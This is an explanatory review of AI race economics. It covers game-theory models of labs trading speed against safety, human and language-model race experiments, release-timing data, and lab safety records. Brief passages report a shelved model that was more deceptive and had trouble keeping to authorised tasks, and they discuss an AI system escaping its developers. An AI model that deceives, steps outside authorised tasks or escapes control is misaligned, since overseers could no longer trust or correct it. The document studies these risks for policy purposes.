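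Adding teams increases the danger in every column of the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Labs today know a good deal about how they compare with their rivals, since anyone can test a released AI model. The race model implies that publishing even more about unreleased AI models would be a mistake. But the teams in it choose their safety levels only once, so they can use information to decide whether to take risks, but not to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

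### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed raise a firm's chance of reaching general AI first, while those spent on safety delay general AI but lower the chance of "doom" if the firm gets there. When more firms split the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so general AI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

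When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that whoever builds general AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and gains 10 if there is no disaster. The winner's expected value is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that drops out while another goes on to build it can expect −20. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, even though all of them would prefer the 0 they would get if nobody built general AI.

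UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, says this could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each. A lab's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it wants either to serve the public or to hold back smaller rivals.

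Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside capabilities work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three labs less safe, although it would still delay general AI.

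Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, because private firms might become more cautious in response. A single firm can have a similar effect if it convincingly commits to moving slowly.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of a terrible disaster would not make the firms stop. If a disaster harms every player regardless of who causes it, the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. In the example above, if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, winning is worth −192 and dropping out −200, so winning is still better by 8. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing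 to invest in reducing the risk.

The cancellation depends on the danger being the same whether or not the firm takes part. If a firm can make the disaster less likely by holding back, a worse disaster gives it more reason to do so.

### When danger makes firms slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which holding back reduces the danger. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete stop to full speed, and each can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' AIs stays within the limits of that knowledge. Once it goes beyond them, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. In this model, pacing means improving AI exactly as fast as safety knowledge advances.

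To see how the firms decide, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as capability does at full speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster stays the same no matter how far capability gets ahead of safety.

If both firms sped up from half speed to full speed, each one's profits would grow about 5 percentage points a year faster, which is half the difference between 20% and 10%. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them. In that case, they would race even if they trusted each other completely, and no promise to go slower would last.

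A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses half of the 20% growth from its own progress, or 10 percentage points, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the yearly risk is above 10%, the leading firm gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a leader that slowed while its rival kept racing would earn 0.340 for every unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 if it raced. This small loss is enough to deter the leader from slowing alone. The firms can sustain pacing if each paces for as long as the other does and threatens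 to race forever if the other stops.

If α is the benefit of a firm's own progress, β the harm from its rival's, and g the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less speed by staying within the limits of that research. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed in the example above, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. When the risk grows with the distance beyond safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace the constant yearly risk with an average that reflects the whole race.

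The claim that no firm can slow down alone is therefore true at low and moderate levels of danger but false at high ones, provided that the firms recognise the danger. Real cutoffs may be far higher than the ones in this example, though. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year, and if even a modest part of that growth depended on staying at full speed, only an enormous risk would persuade a profit-seeking lab to hold back. The leader also races on if safety has already fallen far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

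### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see only the models their rivals release. A firm that breaks its promise can then race in secret until it releases its new model. If staying safe means advancing at half speed and models stay secret for a year, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond.

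Pacing therefore cannot last when the danger is low, however short the delay before release. At moderate levels of danger, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is high enough, it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by tracking a lab's internal progress and disclosing it before release.

This result differs from the 2013 model, in which ignorance was safest, because the firms in the newer model make repeated choices. They can use what they learn to punish a firm that cheats, which discourages cheating. Labs release new AI systems every few months, so the newer model is more realistic for most of the race. But if one lab came close to a decisive lead, its rivals might have no later chance to punish it, and the 2013 model would describe the situation better.

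An evaluator could address both concerns by confirming that a lab had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how capable its unreleased models were. Rivals would learn of any cheating, but not how much risk they would have to take to overtake the leader.

### When a safety warning spurs a rival

Safety warnings can also show rivals how far ahead a lab is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses the problem behind that remark. If a lab shows that its model is dangerous, rivals may conclude that the model is also very good and hurry to catch up.

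In Ding's numerical example, a rival gains 10 by speeding up if the lab that issued the warning is well advanced, and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also subtracts 3 from the rival's payoff, and another 3 for added accident risk once the hazard is confirmed. The rival then speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the lab is well advanced.

Among labs that find such a hazard, 70% are advanced. If all these labs had to publish what they found, the rival would always speed up. When publishing is voluntary, only 18% of the advanced labs issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others, because advanced labs have the most to lose if the rival speeds up. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress and speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

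Warnings can still reduce the overall danger. If a lab's only reward for issuing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt the lab, it will do so only when the defenders' response reduces the danger by more than the rival's hurry adds. A separate reward for reporting, such as publicity or a subsidy, can lead the lab to issue warnings that increase the danger. In Ding's example, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points with no separate reward and by 0.039 points with a small one. With a large reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points.

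Giving labs a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings works better than public warnings alone. In the example, the rival then speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. With the same intermediate reward in both cases, accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The improvement would be smaller if information leaked from the channel.

Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, is better evidence that labs react to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported that it began this work within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But starting a mathematics project is much easier than releasing the next frontier model early.

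### What a common rule would change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. A lab that devotes more to capabilities finishes sooner but reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge.

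Each lab goes faster than the labs would choose together, for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, which arises because a lab that slows down makes every lab safer but counts only the benefit to itself. The second is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab can improve its chance of winning by arriving early. That improvement doesn't benefit the three labs as a group, because one of them will win the prize whatever their speed.

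A numerical example shows the size of these forces. Suppose each lab's ordinary business is worth 1 and commercial leadership is worth another 3. If the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of leadership and an expected total of 2. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of leadership by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of that total. Getting the money a month earlier is worth another 0.25%, so a month's delay costs the lab 2.75% of its expected total.

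A lab that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by waiting together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, no lab gets ahead or falls behind, and waiting only delays the money. The labs would then accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by just 0.25 points, 1/33 of the reduction a racing lab requires.

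With N labs, the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, and the hurdle under a common rule is r. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. More labs raise the racing hurdle because each lab counts a smaller part of the benefit of waiting and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
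|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is close to a pause on capabilities research. The labs still reach the end of the race because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A rule that allowed a delay of only a year would achieve much less, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

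### Why one careful lab isn't enough

If only one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. This supports part of Amodei's case for a race to the top, since the rivals slow down somewhat, but it supports a binding limit much more.

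The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. They respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with the labs' ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, since in their model rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution.

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. The racing labs would also raise their share for capabilities research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. In this model, audits like those in the White House accord make AI safer without slowing the race.

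Publishing everything would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. Gan imagines that every lab shares each discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would advance every lab's AI, and a lab deciding whether to do more research would face all the danger that its own work created.

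Supporters of openness don't usually make this argument, because they hope openness will speed up progress. The argument also requires much more than releasing open-weight models. A lab that published its discoveries a few months late would keep a few months' head start, and one that kept some research secret would have a reason to speed that research up. The model also doesn't include foreign labs or criminals, who could read the discoveries too.

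### The judgements behind Gan's numbers

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs to Gan's model. Both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then calculated how large the reward for a head start must be to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard, but it does estimate how much they would slow down under other arrangements if the scenario were right.

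The conclusion about what drives the race also depends on these choices. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The average of the two is 65%.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. A common rule would still lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no reward for a head start can make half the computing power an equilibrium, because the labs would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median forecasts of 5% to 10%. Those forecasts include the possibility that no rapid takeoff happens, so the figure for a takeoff at full speed should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

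### How competition can also improve safety

In ordinary industries, more competition doesn't always mean faster progress. Philippe Aghion and colleagues proposed an inverted-U relationship in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data on British firms' patents. Competition encourages innovation up to a point, because firms level with their rivals can earn more by getting ahead. Beyond that point it discourages innovation, because firms that have fallen behind see little profit in catching up.

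The leading AI labs are closely matched, so on this account competition probably speeds them up, though a lab that fell far behind might give up. The study measured competition by firms' profit margins, so its results can't be used to predict the effect of adding another frontier lab. It also didn't cover safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, one lab supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs an agency money. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and can win sales from the others. Because part of its gain is their loss, the agencies generally spend more on safety than they would if they decided jointly. In Gan's model, the same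 incentive to take business from rivals made labs hurry.

The lab that supplies the model may still spend too little on safety. Suppose extra safety training would cost the lab $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If the lab could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million, even though the lab and the agencies together would gain $4 million. A minimum safety standard could correct this, but one that was too strict could drive the lab out of the market.

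Tough competition also reduces the agencies' profits, so they have less reason to spend on anything, and total safety investment can fall as more agencies enter. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers mistakes that harm the businesses using the AI model, so the result doesn't extend to dangers that mainly affect people outside those businesses.

### What the results depend on

The models that predict a dangerous race assume that being first brings a large reward. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, as it might be if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that adoption will be slow, takeoff lengthens from 18 to about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. When he makes it twice as decisive, as recursive self-improvement might, takeoff shortens to 14.6 months and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

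The models' results also depend on the assumption that extra time improves safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In Gan's, a lab learns about safety at the same rate from weak AI systems as from strong ones. If Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger systems, a delay helps safety more near the end of takeoff than at the beginning. If safety research achieved nothing at all, the common rule in Gan's model would not slow the labs, because waiting would only prolong their exposure to AI systems that were already dangerous.

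The firms in these models care about their own payoffs and ignore most of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Even Gan's common rule sets the pace that would be best for the labs, not for the public. The public might prefer an even slower pace because of the losses it would bear, or it might accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of the wider harm. Several people who run frontier labs say they do, and to the extent that this is true, the models overstate how hard firms would race.

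Gan's model also places every lab in the same country, where one rule can bind them all. That rule delays takeoff by 51 months, far longer than America's lead over China. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, they would overtake the American labs long before the 69 months were over, and the world would face the danger from Chinese AI as well as the 6% remaining under the American rule.

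## What experiments and company records show

Mathematical models rely on assumptions about how rivals behave. Experiments let researchers watch people choose between speed and safety, and company records show what AI labs have done, but rarely why.

### 338 people in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as heads of rival companies. Their analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The points a player earned in the round depended on both choices:

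| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a 100-point prize, and players who tied got 50 each.

Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. That risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The risk applied only to the winner, or to both players if they tied. A loser kept the points from each round.

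Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about equally often. They also expected people who liked gambling in a separate test to take more risks in the race, but the difference was not significant. They added the 10% group later. After the first round of play, its members were not significantly more likely to choose Unsafe than the other players.

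In the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round, the best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

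The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a careful rival, the estimates imply that a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking.

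Copying a rival can be sensible in this game. The table gives the average points for players who make the same choice in every round of an average race:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

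At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching the rival, though at 90% the two replies to an unsafe rival earn almost the same. Players who responded to an unsafe rival by choosing Unsafe may therefore have been trying to earn more rather than acting out of fear. At 60%, two safe players also earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones, so both would gain from a way to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle range, in which both racing and pacing can last.

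The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't measure how much risk competition added. An Unsafe choice exposed only the player who made it to the setback, so the experiment also leaves out the risk that one competitor's choices can impose on others. Because each choice depended on everything before it, a link between one player's move and the other's next move doesn't prove that the first caused the second. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work, which could raise suspicions of bias, but the paper plainly reports that its registered predictions failed.

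### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models in races with two to five players. The larger races use a formula that extends the two-player payoffs. If one of three players chooses Unsafe, it earns 1.71 points in the round and the other two earn 0.14 each. If all three choose Safe, each earns 0.33.

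The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could still respond differently to risk, a rival's last move or their own position. Adding players didn't steadily make the models more or less careful. In the larger races, whether leaders or followers took more risks depended on the model and the personality the researchers had assigned it.

Before interpreting the results, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game by asking them 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. Models with good recall of the rules sometimes failed to keep track of the race or calculate an expected payoff. A model that is ahead but wrongly places itself behind may choose Unsafe to catch up, which would look like needless risk-taking to someone who saw only its choices.

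The researchers also found that supplying correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices could change what a model did later, even though the rules were the same. If a model's caution depends on how a choice is labeled, its choices are weak evidence of how it would behave in a real race. One mistake can also alter every later round, so when a model gave an answer that the program couldn't read and the program filled in a choice for it, the researchers treated the whole race as contaminated.

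Neither study shows how firms behave. A lab's decisions involve managers, investors, lawyers and staff who may resign, and nobody can tell them that the risk is exactly 60%. The human experiment makes it more plausible that one lab's carelessness could spread to others, but only company records can show whether this has happened.

### How quickly labs follow one another's releases

Customers give labs a strong reason to keep releasing models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

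Zhang and colleagues estimate that if a leading developer stopped releasing models, it would lose its share at a rate of almost nine tenths a year. This supports the labs' claim that slowing down alone would hurt them. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and a large company that has built its systems around one model would probably switch more slowly.

Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. It released eight of the 30 frontier models in that part of the data, and its median release came one week after a rival's. Other developers released the remaining 22 models, or about one every five weeks, so if Anthropic had picked its dates at random, its typical release would still have come less than four weeks after a rival's. The actual gap is noticeably shorter, which suggests that Anthropic was responding quickly to its competitors,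 but eight releases are too few to rule out luck.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when labs built their models. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the charts, notes that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. A lab holding such a model could respond to a rival within days.

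In the OpenRouter data, an existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable model came out. It fell by about 21% in the few four-week periods without a comparable release nearby. A steep fall after a rival's launch therefore doesn't show that the launch caused it.

To get around this, Zhang and colleagues worked out which models gained the share that older ones lost. Their method assumes that models more than six months old stay as attractive as they were if their prices don't change. Under most reasonable versions of that assumption, newer rivals account for 76% to 90% of the loss. With a one-year cutoff, the figure drops to 53%, but then no models in the early part of the data are old enough to serve as the standard for comparison.

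### Why a planner might release models more often

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI firms release models too seldom, whereas most arguments about an AI race imply that they release them too often. A better model benefits customers by more than they pay for it, and labs release less often than would be best because they have no reason to count that extra benefit. The prospect of taking sales from rivals pushes labs to release more often, because those sales are a gain to the lab but not to the industry. In the paper's main estimate, the profit taken from rivals is only about three quarters of the benefit that customers don't pay for.

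The paper then simulates how often two competing firms would release models, compared with a cartel that maximised their joint profit and a planner who also counted the benefit to customers.

| Cost of one release, as a share of the industry's annual revenue | Competing firms | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 releases a year each | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
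| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The cartel's figures fit the worry that labs which agree to slow down may be protecting their profits. The figures for Zhang and colleagues' planner don't show that faster releases would be safe, because the planner adds up profits and customers' benefits and subtracts the firms' costs, without counting harm to anyone else. Safety work enters the calculation only as part of the cost of a release, along with evaluation and server setup.

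Adding such harm could reverse the result. Suppose each release costs the firm 0.6% of the industry's annual revenue and causes expected harm to outsiders worth another 3.4%. A planner who counted both would face a cost of 4% and make four releases a year, the same number as the competing firms. If the industry earned $100 billion a year, the harm to outsiders would be $3.4 billion per release. A one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion, nearly three times as much. The planner's 12 releases are therefore no reassurance to someone who believes that each frontier release carries even that small a risk.

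The simulation also assumes that the best available technology improves at the same rate however often the firms release models, so the table is about when to sell a model, not how fast to develop the next one. The paper separately concludes that firms invest too little in improving their models, but that comparison also leaves out harm to outsiders.

### Where the speed comes from

Competition can speed up development by giving labs more computing power, better methods or more productive researchers, and the evidence for each is different.

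In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed that training took more computation.

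By several estimates, algorithms have been improving quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of these estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. Another research team estimated three times a year, and Amodei guessed four. At three times a year, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years.

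"Algorithms" here includes the choice of training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the 10²⁶ used at the frontier, where the balance may be different. The result still suggests that labs can gain a lot from collecting and filtering data, which depends more on money and staff than on a brilliant idea.

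Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab uses most of its experiments to find out what doesn't work, so a training method that saves computation may have taken a great deal of computation to discover.

Competition most plausibly matters through its effect on spending on computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Investors provide this money partly because they expect a large reward for the winner, and a lab without close rivals would have less reason to spend it so soon.

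The labs compete for the same chips. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold, some of its extra computing power would probably otherwise have gone to other buyers. That could change which lab leads without speeding up the whole industry by the same amount.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its systems. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with the latest model as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

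Outsiders have tried to check how much this speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to calls for new regulation, but readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The removal makes METR's estimates hard to judge. If Anthropic is right about the effect on other developers, rivalry can also slow progress by keeping discoveries secret.

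Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. He argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. In one version of his calculation, the speed of progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. If both grew fourfold, labour would multiply the speed by about 2.1 and computing power by about 1.9. Counting Anthropic's extra computing power reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, the race for investment matters more to Anthropic's pace than METR's estimate implies.

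The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Both may have come from the same training method, which Anthropic adopted a year later. If so, Anthropic's speed-up owes less to AI doing research than to the company catching up with OpenAI. But coding agents became much more useful in the same period, so it isn't possible to tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

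The rate of AI progress depends on what people measure, so different measures can support opposite conclusions about whether competition has suddenly accelerated it. Labs first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that since the start of 2026 OpenAI has been improving at text prediction between four and ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do haven't sped up as much. Capabilities can also improve when text prediction barely changes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

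### When safety work gave way

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week that May to meet a launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests from months to days, in the way Brundage describes. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. This suggests that quick tests can miss dangerous capabilities, which is a better reason for concern than the shorter schedule by itself. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

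The labs have also changed their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

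Axios reported that Anthropic's revised policy of early 2026 commits the company to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, which is generally when waiting would hurt its competitive position least. If two labs were level and both followed this rule, neither would have to wait.

Both clauses allow a lab to respond to a rival's risk by taking a risk of its own, as many players did in the experiment. There is a reasonable case for this, because one company's restrictions protect fewer people if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. The argument is stronger for misuse, where an attacker can pick the least protected model, than for loss of control. A second AI system that escapes its developers adds a new danger even if one has already escaped.

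Max Tegmark told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic stood out only because it talked so much about safety. He also blames the companies for those incentives, arguing that the race might never have become so intense if they had asked lawmakers to make their voluntary promises compulsory.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite the commercial cost. This is the clearest recent case of a lab putting safety ahead of a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

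The case supports only a narrow conclusion, because customers notice faults like these, which would have hurt sales. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face breach and honour Altman's endorsement of pacing. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, only weeks after the planned release of its predecessor. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a short delay to fix a serious and visible fault, but it is still unknown whether it would accept a long one for a danger that its customers can't see.

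### Grades and budgets

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies' practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and every other company a grade in the D range. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very capable systems.

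OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored slightly higher than they had in July 2025, after months of intense competition, so these grades don't show a steady race to the bottom. But the index relies heavily on what companies publish, and a lab can earn marks for a well-written policy without doing more testing. The institute is also a party to the debate, although the graders are independent of it.

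Spending data would be harder to embellish, but there is little of it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

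Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its partnership with Accenture, or about $200 million a year. That is about half a percent of what the company spends on computing, now at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The comparison gives a sense of how small outside evaluation is relative to the business it is supposed to check, though Anthropic's safety budget also pays for its own researchers and their experiments.

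In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its computing power, how much of its research AI carries out, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It writes that it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. The company thus admits that it would run itself differently if its rivals agreed to slow down, and outsiders could use the numbers to check whether it does.

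Budgets are still an imperfect guide. Much of the work that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also makes it follow ordinary instructions, and a lab could count the cost as either safety or capabilities. A lab could also spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its budget fell, because its other spending was growing fourfold.

### Why the order of events doesn't prove the cause

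OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and may have chosen the date to upstage Google. This does not establish that competition cut the testing short, because Google had announced the conference date months earlier, and OpenAI could have started testing sooner and still launched on the same day. The tests may have been short because of the deadline, because training finished late, or because OpenAI believed a week was enough.

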